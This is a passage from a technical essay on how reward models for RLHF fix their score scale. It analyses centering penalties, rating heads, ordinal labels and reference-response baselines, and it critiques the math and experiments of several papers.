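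They had predicted this result for a different reason. They argued that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of the network's internal state vectors too uneven, which harms its performance on new data, and that a loss that widens the gaps should make the problem worse. The identification argument suggests a second cause that could also contribute, but their experiment didn't test this inference. A good response that loses to a better one gets the same label as a bad response, and a poor response that beats a worse one gets the same label as a good one. The network then has to fit contradictory labels about what good responses look like.

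### Two heads on one network

Zhang and colleagues give their model, SMORM, both a comparison head and a rating head, so that one score doesn't have to fit both kinds of label. The two data sets needn't share any prompts. The rating head's RewardBench score, computed from the average of its attribute scores, rose in all four experiments.

| Language model | Comparisons | Ratings | Trained on ratings alone | Trained jointly |
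|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The 14-point gain in the last row is large and requires no additional ratings. But joint training also added 40,000 comparisons, so we can't attribute the whole gain to how well the two losses work together. The starting score of 66.0 is also low. Averaging HelpSteer2's attributes gives verbosity as much weight as correctness, and Ahrabian and colleagues scored much higher using the same ratings with better weights, though they used a different language model.

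The comparison head also improved. For Gemma 2B, the head's RewardBench score rose from 68.2 to 72.8 with the larger data sets and from 64.2 to 71.0 with the smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested for reward hacking. They used the reward models to train a small language model by reinforcement learning and to pick the best of up to 405 responses, then scored the results with a larger reward model as the judge. In one reinforcement learning test, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's own scores kept rising while the judge's scores rose slowly and then fell. With SMORM, the judge's scores kept rising, whether the researchers used both heads or only the comparison head. SMORM also did best when the test prompts came from a different source than its training data. With the larger Mistral reward model, however, the ordinary model showed no clear hacking on these prompts, so SMORM improved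 quality there rather than preventing a collapse.

Ratings on several attributes may make hacking harder, as the SMORM paper suggests, because a response must be good in several ways to get a high score. But the paper's tests don't show whether SMORM's scores are comparable across prompts, because adding a different constant to each prompt's scores wouldn't change which response or behavior is best in either use.

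Nothing in the loss fixes the comparison head's offset. Suppose the network's internal state contains the average quality of responses to the prompt and how far this response is above or below that average. For A's better response, these are 3.5 and 0.5. The rating head has to add them to get 4. The comparison head needs only the difference from the average, because the average itself cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Any weight on the average therefore gives the same pairwise loss. With a weight of −1, the comparison head would score A's responses −3 and −4 and B's responses 0 and −1, ranking both of B's above both of A's.

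Comparisons wouldn't correct this weight. Hong and colleagues derive that each training step changes the comparison head's weights in proportion to the difference between the two responses' internal states. A number that is the same for both responses adds nothing to that difference, so its weight stays at its random starting value. In a real network, the internal states also change during training, and the ratings may help them represent prompt-level quality better. But the comparison loss still doesn't train the comparison head to use that representation correctly. A developer filtering across prompts should therefore use the rating head, much as Yan and colleagues keep the regression output and discard the ranking one.

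SMORM's mathematical results don't close this gap. One lemma bounds the average error in predicted preferences by

¼ × E[√(2 × squared error of the scores)].

The constant assumes that the errors in the two scores don't tend to have opposite signs. If the scores are close to the truth, the preferences are too, but accurate preferences don't guarantee accurate scores. For example, adding 40 to every correct score for one prompt leaves the predicted preferences perfect but produces a squared error of 1,600. The lemma therefore explains how ratings could improve predicted preferences, but gives no reason to expect comparisons to anchor the scores.

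A theorem in the same paper appears to go further. It puts a lower limit on a response's average attribute score, r_m, given its comparison score, r_s:

r_m ≥ c·r_s − ε.

But the theorem assumes that the internal states have bounded length, so some large enough ε would satisfy the inequality for any two heads. The inequality would be useful for setting a threshold only if ε were small, and the theorem doesn't show that it is.

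### Labels of good, normal and bad

Labels much coarser than a five-point rating may be enough to place prompts relative to one another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines comparisons with the labels good, normal and bad. Its reward model is a language model that, given a prompt and response, assigns a probability to each digit from 1 to 9. The reward is the average digit, weighted by these probabilities. For each pair, training increases the probability that a digit drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response.

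The fixed range of 1 to 9 does not anchor the scores by itself. If the model is certain of both digits, 9 against 8 gives a probability of 1, and so does 2 against 1. Training tends to push preferred responses toward 9 and rejected ones toward 1 on every prompt, however good the responses are, which would again give A and B the same midpoint.

The quality labels restrict good responses to digits from 7 to 9, normal ones to 4 to 6 and bad ones to 1 to 3. If both of A's responses are good and both of B's are bad, training now favors digits from 7 to 9 for A and from 1 to 3 for B, with the preferred response higher in each pair. When a pair's two labels differ, any digits in the two ranges satisfy this restriction equally well, so the researchers loosen it so that training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Pairs without quality labels use the ordinary comparison loss, and a developer can mix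 them freely with pairs that have labels.

Adding the labels had mixed effects on ranking. For models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, scores fell by 0.2 to 2.4 points on RewardBench but rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a benchmark of questions with verifiable answers. The researchers blame noise in the labels, most of which came from an AI model with light manual correction. They got more consistent gains on role-playing conversations, for which they had finer manual labels. When they trained on these conversations and an equal number of unlabeled general comparisons, the top-scoring response was a good one for 55.8 percent of questions, compared with 54.1 percent without the quality labels and 51.2 percent with ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

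The paper also tests the anchor directly by having the 32-billion-parameter model score 100 good and 100 bad responses selected by experts. Without quality labels in training, the model already scored most good responses above 5 and most bad ones below 5. With the labels, most good responses scored between 7 and 9 and most bad ones between 1 and 3. The separation without labels is further evidence that networks trained on comparisons can learn part of a common scale, even though the loss doesn't guarantee it. But clearly good and clearly bad responses are easy to tell apart. Most of a filter's difficult decisions are between responses of middling quality, where labels with three levels help little.

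### Ratings first, comparisons afterward

Developers often train on ratings and comparisons in sequence rather than together. Wang and colleagues' best model on RewardBench learned from ratings first and comparisons second, and its scores ended up far outside the rating scale. They also extrapolated the model's weights, which would have exaggerated any shift, so it's unclear how much of it came from the comparisons alone.

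We should expect the scores to shift somewhat in any case. Once training no longer uses the ratings, the loss doesn't change if all of a prompt's scores rise or fall by the same amount. Every score depends on the same network weights, so an update that widens one pair's gap can also move the midpoints of many other pairs, and later updates won't necessarily move them back.

Yan and colleagues analyze the simplest version of this drift, in which all scores move by the same amount. They argue that small shifts accumulate under a ranking loss, so the average score generally doesn't settle as training continues. On Istella, average scores drifted under three ranking losses over 100,000 training steps. The averages stayed stable when the loss included the imaginary document with a score of zero.

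Google's advertising system trains continuously on new clicks. After five months of training on a ranking loss alone, a model's average predicted click probability was 99.6 percent below that of the existing system, which used a pointwise loss. Ranking quality also fell by 1.8 percent, which the researchers attribute to the same instability. Training on a weighted sum of the two losses kept the average prediction close to the existing system's and improved the ranking by 0.9 percent.

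Reward models train for a much shorter time, so their drift may be much smaller. A shift common to all prompts would not change the ranking of responses in one list, though it would invalidate a fixed threshold. It would be more damaging if different prompts drifted by different amounts. We can't estimate the size of that effect from the advertising results, because they cover only the average prediction and the ranking within each query.

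A developer could try to repair the scale after training by fitting a straight line from the scores to a set of ratings. This corrects the global offset and converts the scores into rating points on average, but a single slope and intercept can't correct offsets that differ from prompt to prompt. In the advertising system, a similar correction fixed the average click prediction but left the ranking as poor as before.

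Keeping some rated responses in the training data throughout is safer, because the pointwise loss then penalizes drift as it happens. Another option is to reverse the order, as ArmoRM does by fitting its attribute scores to ratings on top of a network already trained on comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, finishing with the ratings gave a slightly lower RewardBench score. A developer could judge whether that drop is worth accepting by checking the scores against held-out ratings across prompts, before and after training on comparisons.

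## What do penalties that pull rewards toward zero pin down?

A developer who has only comparisons can still stop a reward model's scores from floating freely, by adding a term to the training loss that pulls them toward zero. The best-known version comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who needed it because free offsets spoil the median and minimum of an ensemble. For each pair, the loss becomes

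loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²,

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and η is a small positive number. The paper prints the second term with a plus sign in a quantity that training maximizes, which would push the sum of the two scores away from zero without limit. Its text describes pulling the sum toward zero, so the sign is evidently a slip.

### One condition for each pair

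Let m be the midpoint of the two scores and g the gap between them, so that r⁺ = m + g/2 and r⁻ = m − g/2. The sum of the scores is 2m, and the loss is

−log σ(g) + 4ηm².

The first term depends only on the gap and the second only on the midpoint. If each prompt's offset can vary freely, training can minimize the two terms separately. It moves every midpoint to zero and leaves every gap at the value the comparisons alone would give. The solution is the same whether η is 0.001 or 10, although training takes longer to reach it when η is smaller.

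In the example of prompts A and B, both pairs end up with scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so the better response to B, of quality 1, outscores the worse response to A, of quality 3. The penalty fixes the global offset and every prompt offset without new labels, but only by convention. That is enough for an ensemble, because all its members now share the same convention.

Centering each pair constrains the scores much more than giving them an average of zero. A developer can set the average to zero after training by subtracting the average score over many responses from every score. This removes only the global offset, so it can't change the order of any two responses. The penalty imposes a separate condition on every pair, so it can reverse the order of responses to different prompts.

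How much harm it does to center scores on every prompt depends on how much the prompts really differ. In HelpSteer, about a quarter of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts, and a reward model centered on every prompt would lose all of it. In HelpSteer2, reward models' scores vary between prompts far more than human ratings do, so centering might even improve a filter, because it would remove a lot of arbitrary variation and very little real variation.

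### A network scores one response at a time

That last argument applies to a prompt's average score over all the responses it might receive. The penalty also pushes the midpoint of each pair toward zero, even when both responses are unusually good. Because the network scores each response without seeing the other, it can't make every midpoint zero without memorizing its training data. The result is a compromise that also affects the gaps between scores.

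The conflict is easiest to see when annotators compare several responses to one prompt. If they compare y1 with y2 and also y1 with y3, both midpoints can be zero only if y2 and y3 have the same score. When they compare every pair among n responses with scores s1 to sn, the penalties add up to

η[(n − 2)(s1² + … + sn²) + (s1 + … + sn)²].

When a prompt has three or more responses, the first part of the centering penalty is a ridge penalty, meaning a penalty on squared size. It pulls each score toward zero individually, which shrinks the gaps between scores. This part disappears when there are only two responses.

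Something similar happens when every response appears in only one pair, because a network gives similar responses similar scores. Suppose that half the responses to a prompt are good and half are bad, that pairs form at random, and that 73 percent of annotators prefer the good response in a mixed pair. Without a penalty, the fitted gap between good and bad is 1. The penalty shrinks this gap because it pulls each pair's midpoint toward zero, and the midpoint is positive for two good responses and negative for two bad ones. The fitted gap falls to 0.91 for η = 0.01 and 0.52 for η = 0.1. Good responses still score higher than bad ones, but the score differences no longer give the log-odds of a preference, and a strong penalty leaves a weaker signal for telling good from bad.

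### The penalty in use

TRL, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, offers Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty as an option. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a page of TRL's documentation, the option is off by default and the recommended weight is 0.01. The page presents the penalty as a way to get an average output of zero without subtracting the average afterward, but it doesn't mention that the two methods differ in how they treat different prompts.

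The clearest evidence that a centering penalty can lower accuracy comes from reward models that judge answers about images as well as text. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a series of design choices for such models. Its default setup used a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters and about 200,000 preference pairs. Accuracy fell on several measures as the weight of the centering penalty rose from 0 to 0.1, so the final model, trained on 2.8 million pairs, has no such penalty.

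If the model could shift each prompt's scores freely, a centering penalty shouldn't reduce accuracy. Shrinking gaps could explain part of the loss, especially near 0.1. The network also has to learn and subtract the value of a typical response to each prompt, which uses capacity without improving any ranking within a prompt. Zhang and colleagues don't test either explanation, and a result from one model and one mix of data may not carry over to text alone. Their benchmarks also compare only responses to the same prompt, so they would not show any effect on filtering.

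### Centering a whole batch

Hong and colleagues proposed a looser condition, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. Training processes the data in batches. If a batch has b pairs, it has 2b rewards, and the penalty is

λR̄²,

where R̄ is the average of those 2b rewards and λ is the weight. The gaps cancel out of R̄, which is simply the average of the b midpoints.

The table compares the two penalties on prompts A and B, assuming both pairs are in the same batch and omitting the weights.

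| Scores | A, better | A, worse | B, better | B, worse | Per-pair penalty, average | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 4 |
| True quality minus 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 9 | 0 |
| Each pair centered on zero | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompts the wrong way round, minus 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The batch penalty allows both the second row, which keeps A's responses above B's, and the last row, which wrongly puts them below. It is therefore no more informative than the per-pair penalty, but it interferes less with whatever the network has learned about the prompts.

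That holds for a single fixed batch. Over many random batches, the penalty does put some pressure on individual pairs. If the midpoints have an overall average μ and a variance V, the expected value of R̄² is

μ² + V/b.

The first term pulls the global offset to zero. The second pulls the midpoints toward one another, but b divides it. Hong and colleagues used batches of 128. At equal weights, the pull on the variance of the midpoints is then 512 times weaker than under the per-pair penalty. With a variance of 10 and λ = 0.01, the second term adds less than 0.001 to a loss that is typically several tenths, so a single pass through the data would hardly move the prompt offsets. (If each processor averages only over its own share of a batch, the effective b is smaller. At b = 1, the batch penalty is a quarter of the per-pair one.)

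Hong and colleagues designed the penalty for another purpose, which was to hold down rewards of extreme size. Its gradient doesn't do this. Changing any one reward by a small amount changes R̄ by 1/(2b) of that amount, so the derivative of R̄² with respect to that reward is

2R̄ × 1/(2b) = R̄/b.

A penalty on a batch's average reward pushes every score in the batch equally hard. If the average is 2, the penalty pushes them all down, including one already at −10. A batch with rewards of 20 and −20 averages zero, so it incurs no penalty.

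The preprint gives a different gradient, in which the push on each response is proportional to its own reward. That gradient would be correct for a penalty on the average of the squared rewards, but the paper's penalty is on the square of the average reward. The abstract Hong and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML still describes the method as constraining rewards of abnormally large magnitude. If the training code computes the loss as the paper defines it, the software will have derived the right gradient automatically, so the error affects the explanation but not the experiments.

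### Better on hard questions, worse on easy ones

The main experiment used RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model judges content or style. Each question comes in three versions: an easy one where the better response has the more attractive style, a normal one where the styles match, and a hard one where the worse response has the more attractive style. Hong and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on about 80,000 comparisons that the developer Skywork had collected. The table gives accuracy in percent.

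| Weight λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Accuracy rose by almost 8 points on hard questions, the result the paper emphasizes, but it fell by 6.5 points on easy ones and 1.5 on normal ones, and the overall score didn't change. The model seems to have become less sensitive to style without getting better at judging content. This can still be useful. Hong and colleagues cite a finding that accuracy on hard questions best predicts the quality of language models trained on a reward model's scores, while accuracy on easy questions barely predicts it.

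They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning, once with an ordinary reward model and once with their own at λ = 0.001. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses with a reference model's and corrects the win rate for length.

| Language model | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
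| Ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Reward model with the batch penalty | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The drop in length is large, but the win rate rose by only 0.61 points, from 8.41 to 9.02, a difference small enough that it could well be chance. The 7 percent increase described in the abstract is relative to the 8.41 win rate.

### What could explain the gains?

At these weights, the direct effect of the penalty is mostly to shift every score by the same amount, which doesn't change any ranking. So it's puzzling that RM-Bench accuracy changed at all.

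An unequal comparison might explain these results. The reward model with λ = 0 was Skywork's released model, which Hong and colleagues did not retrain, so it may differ from the others in more than the penalty. This doesn't seem to explain the RM-Bench results, because Hong and colleagues trained the model with λ = 0.0001 themselves and it scored almost the same as Skywork's, and accuracy on hard questions then rose steadily with λ. It could still explain the results for the language models, since that comparison includes only Skywork's model and the one with λ = 0.001.

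The gains were smaller in Hong and colleagues' matched experiment, where the Eurus loss did worse than plain Bradley-Terry training. Accuracy on new pairs from familiar sources changed by less than half a percentage point. On new prompts and on responses from unfamiliar language models, agreement with the true ranking rose in every case, but only by 0.001 to 0.024 in Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. The 3-billion-parameter models gained more than the smaller ones, so the effect may grow with model size.

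Hong and colleagues' explanation is that the penalty evens out the lengths of the network's internal state vectors. They also blame uneven lengths for the Eurus loss's poor results. The length of the final layer's weight vector hardly changes in training, so the Bradley-Terry loss widens gaps mainly by changing the internal states. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, add that the size of each pair's update under this loss also depends on how far apart the two internal states are. Hong and colleagues did find more even lengths with their penalty, but they attribute the change to a gradient that pulls in outliers. The penalty doesn't have that gradient, so the more even lengths remain unexplained.

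Suppose a reward model has learned only that longer responses tend to win, and scores each response as w times its length in hundreds of words. In a typical pair, the preferred response has 500 words and the rejected one 400. The gap between their scores is w, but their average is 4.5w. The batch penalty is therefore about 20λw², which is a ridge penalty on the model's weight on length. If longer responses always won, training on the Bradley-Terry loss alone would keep increasing w. With the penalty, w stops at about 2.3 for λ = 0.001 and 0.8 for λ = 0.01.

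The penalty is this strong because it acts on the average length, which is much larger than the difference in length within a pair. It would also limit the weight on any other feature that is common to most responses and varies little between them, probably including many features of style. This would fit the shift from easy to hard questions. A network can avoid this effect, though, by learning to add a constant of −4.5w to every score. Hong and colleagues' experiments don't address how quickly real networks learn to do this. Someone could test the idea by giving the final layer a separate constant that adjusts quickly and checking whether the gain on hard questions disappears.

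For the trained language model, we can rule out the offsets as a cause. It was trained with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt. Hong and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt, so training used only the difference between their rewards, and each prompt's offset canceled.

The unit of the scores still mattered because both runs used the same weight, 0.05, for the penalty on drifting from the original language model. Average reward rose from about −11 to −5 with Skywork's reward model and from about −1 to 1 with the penalized one. If these ranges reflect different units, the penalty on drift was in effect stronger in the second run. In the matched experiment, where both reward models came from the same training setup, average reward rose by roughly two units with each. The difference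 in range may therefore come from Skywork's training and not from the missing centering penalty.

A stronger penalty on drift would normally keep a language model's average length close to its starting value of 2,247, so it can't easily explain a fall to 1,337. A more likely explanation is that the reward model gives less credit for length, either because of the batch penalty or because of some other difference from Skywork's model.

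### Limits on the size of scores

Centering leaves the unit alone, at least when each response has its own free score. A midpoint of zero does nothing to stop the gap of a pair with a single label from growing without limit. Penalties on the size of each score do. For one pair, the ridge penalty is

(r⁺)² + (r⁻)² = 2m² + g²/2,

so it pulls both the midpoint and the gap toward zero.

The developers of InternLM2, a family of open language models, used a steeper penalty. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a logarithmic barrier that keeps scores between −5 and 5. Such a barrier adds a multiple of

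−log(5 + r) − log(5 − r)

to the loss for each response. The sum is lowest at a score of zero, changes slowly through most of the range and rises without limit as the score approaches either end.

InternLM2's developers used the barrier to confine every reward model to the same range, so that they could keep their settings from one to the next. They ran three rounds of reinforcement learning and updated the reward model between rounds. A new reward model with a larger unit would have had the same effect as a weaker penalty on drift, which they set at 0.01. Unlike many projects, they didn't rescale the training signal to a standard size, so a change of unit would have directly affected the language model's training.

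The barrier prevents extreme scores, but it doesn't give different models the same unit. Two reward models can both stay between −5 and 5 while one uses only the middle of the range. For the same difference in quality, hurried annotators produced a gap of 0.4 and careful ones a gap of 2.9, and the barrier would hardly change either gap.

The scores and thresholds that Afsharrad and colleagues fit to graded comparisons also need a limit, because they can otherwise grow together without end. The researchers therefore penalized the squared thresholds. In their tests without the penalty, the thresholds grew throughout training, the outermost ones fastest. With a penalty weight of 1, the thresholds settled quickly, and with 0.1 they settled more slowly, sometimes after sudden jumps. The best weight ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the language model and the data.

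Penalizing the thresholds limits the scores indirectly, because the score gap for a "slightly better" pair has to stay between two thresholds that can't move far. The paper's argument that this guarantees a finite solution doesn't cover the strongest label, which has no upper threshold. If "much better" begins at a gap of 3, the predicted probability of that label is 50 percent there, 95 percent at 6 and 99.9 percent at 10. If each score could be set independently, training would keep widening the gap. In a real network, the shared weights probably prevent this, since widening these gaps would also widen the gaps for pairs with milder labels.

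The choice of unit also complicates one of the paper's main results. On RewardBench, the method made 282 errors, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which is an improvement whatever the unit. When the ordinary model ranked a pair wrongly, it did so by 3.8 units on average, compared with 0.5 for the new model, but this difference is harder to interpret. If we read the scores as log-odds, the new model is much less overconfident when it is wrong. However, dividing all of the ordinary model's scores by 7.6 would also have reduced its average error margin to 0.5, without correcting any mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a developer can offset a change of unit by adjusting the strength of the penalty on drift, so the margins on wrongly ranked pairs matter only relative to the margins on correctly ranked ones.

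### Opponents that don't exist

Statisticians who rank sports teams have a more intuitive way to think about these penalties, as made-up game results added to the data. If one team beats another five times out of five, the Bradley-Terry model estimates an infinite difference in strength, which is implausible. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) compares several ways to add made-up results so that the estimate is more sensible.

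One method gives every pair of players a small number δ of extra wins and an equal number of extra losses against each other. An analyst can choose δ by deciding how likely the winner of two players' only game should be to win their next one. That probability is (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ), so 99 percent implies δ = 1/98. The extra games shrink the differences between players but don't fix the zero, because adding 10 to every player's strength doesn't change the predictions.

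The other way is to add a phantom player whose strength is fixed at zero, and to give every real player ρ wins and ρ losses against it. Like a ridge penalty, this shrinks the strengths and fixes the zero. For strengths near zero, it is almost the same as a ridge penalty with a weight of ρ/4. For large strengths it is milder, because the penalty grows in proportion to the strength rather than its square.

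Glickman tried all three on the 2,430 games of Major League Baseball's 2025 regular season. He chose the amount of shrinkage that gave the best predictions for games he had left out of the fit. The table shows the estimated strengths of the strongest and weakest teams, in log-odds.

| Method | Milwaukee | Colorado | Difference | Chance that Milwaukee wins | Fixes the zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
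| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 0.386 | −0.979 | 1.365 | 80% | No |
| Ridge penalty | 0.240 | −0.580 | 0.820 | 69% | Yes |
| Pseudo-games | 0.263 | −0.643 | 0.907 | 71% | No |
| Phantom player | 0.258 | −0.629 | 0.887 | 71% | Yes |

The best ρ was 40, which adds 80 imaginary games to each team's 162 real ones. That much shrinkage suggests that raw Bradley-Terry gaps can be too wide even when data are plentiful. Reward models typically have only one label per pair, so their gaps need shrinking far more.

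The same device works for a reward model if every response gets a win and a loss, each with weight ρ, against an imaginary response that always scores zero. The table below gives the score gap that minimizes the loss for a single pair when each response has its own free score.

| Penalty | One label, weight 0.01 | One label, weight 0.1 | 73 percent agreement, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit | 1 |
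| Per-pair centering | no limit | no limit | 1 |
| Ridge | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| Barrier at −5 and 5 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| Imaginary opponent | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0.89 |

The last three penalties make an unlimited gap finite, but its size depends on the weight the developer happens to choose. They also change the gap where people disagree and the data had already determined it. The barrier changes it least and the ridge penalty most.

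All three also set the midpoint of each pair to zero. The phantom player resembles the extra terms in the Eurus loss, which treat zero as an opponent that correct answers should beat and incorrect answers should lose to. The Eurus terms add information because the result against zero depends on whether the answer is correct. But the phantom player's results are the same for every competitor, so they only encode the assumption that all competitors come from one population centered on zero.

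Glickman recommends phantom players for putting poorly connected or disconnected competitors on a common scale. In baseball, where real games connect all the teams, the phantom games only moderate the ratings that the real results imply. Between two leagues that never play each other, the phantom games are the only basis for comparison. A professional league and an amateur one would both average near zero, and the amateur champion would rank above most of the professionals. In reward-model data, each of the thousands of prompts is like a separate league, because its responses are compared only with each other.

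## Can comparisons with reference responses supply a common zero?

Phantom games can't show how two leagues compare, because they are never actually played, but a real response can take the phantom player's place. If a developer scores each response by how far it is above or below a reference response to the same prompt, zero means "as good as the reference". Whether zero means the same thing on every prompt depends on the references.

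### One constant, or one for each prompt

OpenAI's early work on RLHF used human-written responses to set the zero, but only on average. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then shifted its scores so that the reference summaries, written by the posts' own authors, averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes the same step with responses written by OpenAI's labelers. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a replication of the summarization work, explains that the procedure scores every reference and builds the average into the model's final layer as a single constant.

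This sets the global offset by convention but leaves the prompt offsets unchanged. If a model adds 5 points to the score of every cooking response, those responses still have a 5-point advantage afterward.

Subtracting a reference's score separately for each prompt removes the prompt offset C(x), because both scores include it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference r(x,y) − r(x,ref) is the log-odds that people prefer the response to the reference. For example, if 61 percent of people prefer a summary to its reference, the summary scores 0.45.

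The table applies this to prompts A and B, again assuming that one point of quality corresponds to one unit of log-odds.

| Quality of the references to A and B | A, better | A, worse | B, better | B, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

With references of quality 3 for A and 2 for B, A's responses still score higher than B's, but by one point less than they should. With references of quality 3 and 0, B's bad responses score the same as A's good ones, and with 4 and 0 they score higher. In general, the difference between two prompts' scores is wrong by the difference in quality between their references.

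Human-written references can vary widely in quality. Labelers for Stiennon and colleagues gave the top grade of 7 to only 23 percent of the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. References from a language model vary more systematically, because the model does better on easy prompts. If the model that wrote the responses to A and B also writes the references, their typical quality will be about 3.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Subtracting these values centers each pair of responses on zero, much as a centering penalty would.

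Subtracting a reference response's score therefore sets the zero only by convention, unless the developer knows something about how good the references are. That is sometimes easy to know. When responses are judged only on harmfulness, a polite refusal is about equally harmless whatever the prompt, so it could serve as a common zero, but no stock response is equally helpful for every prompt.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average score of the language model's own current responses to the same prompt. This cancels the prompt offset too, but the zero moves as the language model improves, so the same response could score 1 early in training and −1 later. The guide describes the TRL library's centering penalty as an implementation of this method, but the penalty only pulls scores toward zero and doesn't cancel the offset exactly.

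### Averaging several references

A single sampled reference may happen to be unusually good or bad. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, reduce this risk by averaging. Before reinforcement learning, they sample K responses to each prompt from the starting language model and score them. During training, the reward for a new response y is

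r(x,y) − [r(x,ref1) + … + r(x,refK)]/K.

The method needs no human labels, but the developer has to generate and score K extra responses for every prompt. It also adds noise. If each score has an independent random error with variance s², the difference has variance

s² + s²/K = (1 + 1/K)s².

Using one reference doubles the variance, using five raises it by 20 percent, and using ten raises it by 10 percent. Real differences in quality between the sampled references have a similar effect.

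If the developer keeps the same references throughout training, as Shen and colleagues do, every response to a prompt gets the same extra error. The error doesn't change how those responses rank, but it acts as a new prompt offset with variance s²/K. This is an improvement only if the old offsets had a larger variance. Suppose s is 1. If the old offsets have a standard deviation of 2, a single reference cuts the variance from 4 to 1. If their standard deviation is 0.5, a single reference raises the variance from 0.25 to 1, and the developer needs more than four references to get below 0.25.

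Shen and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, once on ordinary rewards and once on contrastive ones. GPT-4 compared the two models' responses, and three people settled the cases where it rated the responses equal or changed its choice when their order was reversed. On 100 prompts that tested harmlessness, the model trained on contrastive rewards won 32 percent of comparisons and lost 15 percent, with ties on the rest. On a second safety data set, it won 37 percent and lost 31 percent.

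More references helped on prompts that tested helpfulness. The win rate exceeded the loss rate by 2.9 percentage points with one reference, 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. On harmlessness prompts, the margins were 15.7, 11.7 and 17.7, with no clear trend. With 100 prompts, such a margin has a standard error of 7 to 9 points.

Subtracting a constant for each prompt can't change which behavior earns the most reward, so it's surprising that subtraction helped at all. But it can make learning easier. The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network, called a critic, to predict rewards. The critic has to learn each prompt's offset before it can tell whether a high score comes from a good response or from a prompt on which every response scores high. Subtracting a reference removes most of the offset the critic would otherwise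 have to learn.

The unit of the rewards may have changed as well. Shen and colleagues multiply the contrastive reward by

λ = average ordinary reward / average contrastive reward,

where both are running averages, to bring it back to the original scale. But the average ordinary reward depends on the arbitrary global offset. Suppose the two averages are 2 and 0.5, so λ is 4. Adding 10 to every score changes no preference and leaves the contrastive rewards as they were, yet λ becomes 24. Training would then act as if the penalty on drift from the starting model were six times weaker. If the ordinary rewards happened to average −2, λ would be −4, and training would favor the worse responses. Part of the difference between the two language models could therefore come from the strength of this penalty.

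The paper's own explanation for the gains is less convincing. Its theorem is meant to show that contrastive rewards reduce the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. Subtracting one number from all of a prompt's rewards can't do that, since it doesn't change the differences between them. The theorem's formula also fails in a simple case with rewards of 0 and 1. If half of the new responses are good, all the references are bad and the reward model makes no mistakes, the average contrastive reward is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.

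Shen and colleagues also report that their method helped most on challenging prompts, which they identified by the low average scores of the reference responses. Those averages include the prompt offsets, so some of these prompts may have scored low for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

### Rewards that depend on the zero

The choice of zero matters much more when a developer applies a nonlinear transformation to the rewards before training. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) wanted training to concentrate on improving poor responses instead of making good ones score even higher. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response, and they aim for a language model that responds as its starting version would if only its good responses were kept.

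Their formula follows in two steps. By Bayes' rule, this target model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times the probability that it is good. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift instead multiplies the original probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). With β equal to 1, the two match if the reward is the logarithm of the probability of being good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is

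log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,ref)).

Suppose one response beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. Their ordinary rewards differ by 2.3 units, enough to multiply the relative probability of the second response by 10. The transformation reduces this factor to 1.01. The reduction seems sensible, since few people would notice the difference between the responses and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

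*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes Preference As Reward (PAR), which leaves out the logarithm. Its reward is σ(r(x,y) − r(x,ref)), the predicted probability that the response beats the reference, averaged over several references. The table shows what each transformation does to two responses whose scores are one unit apart.

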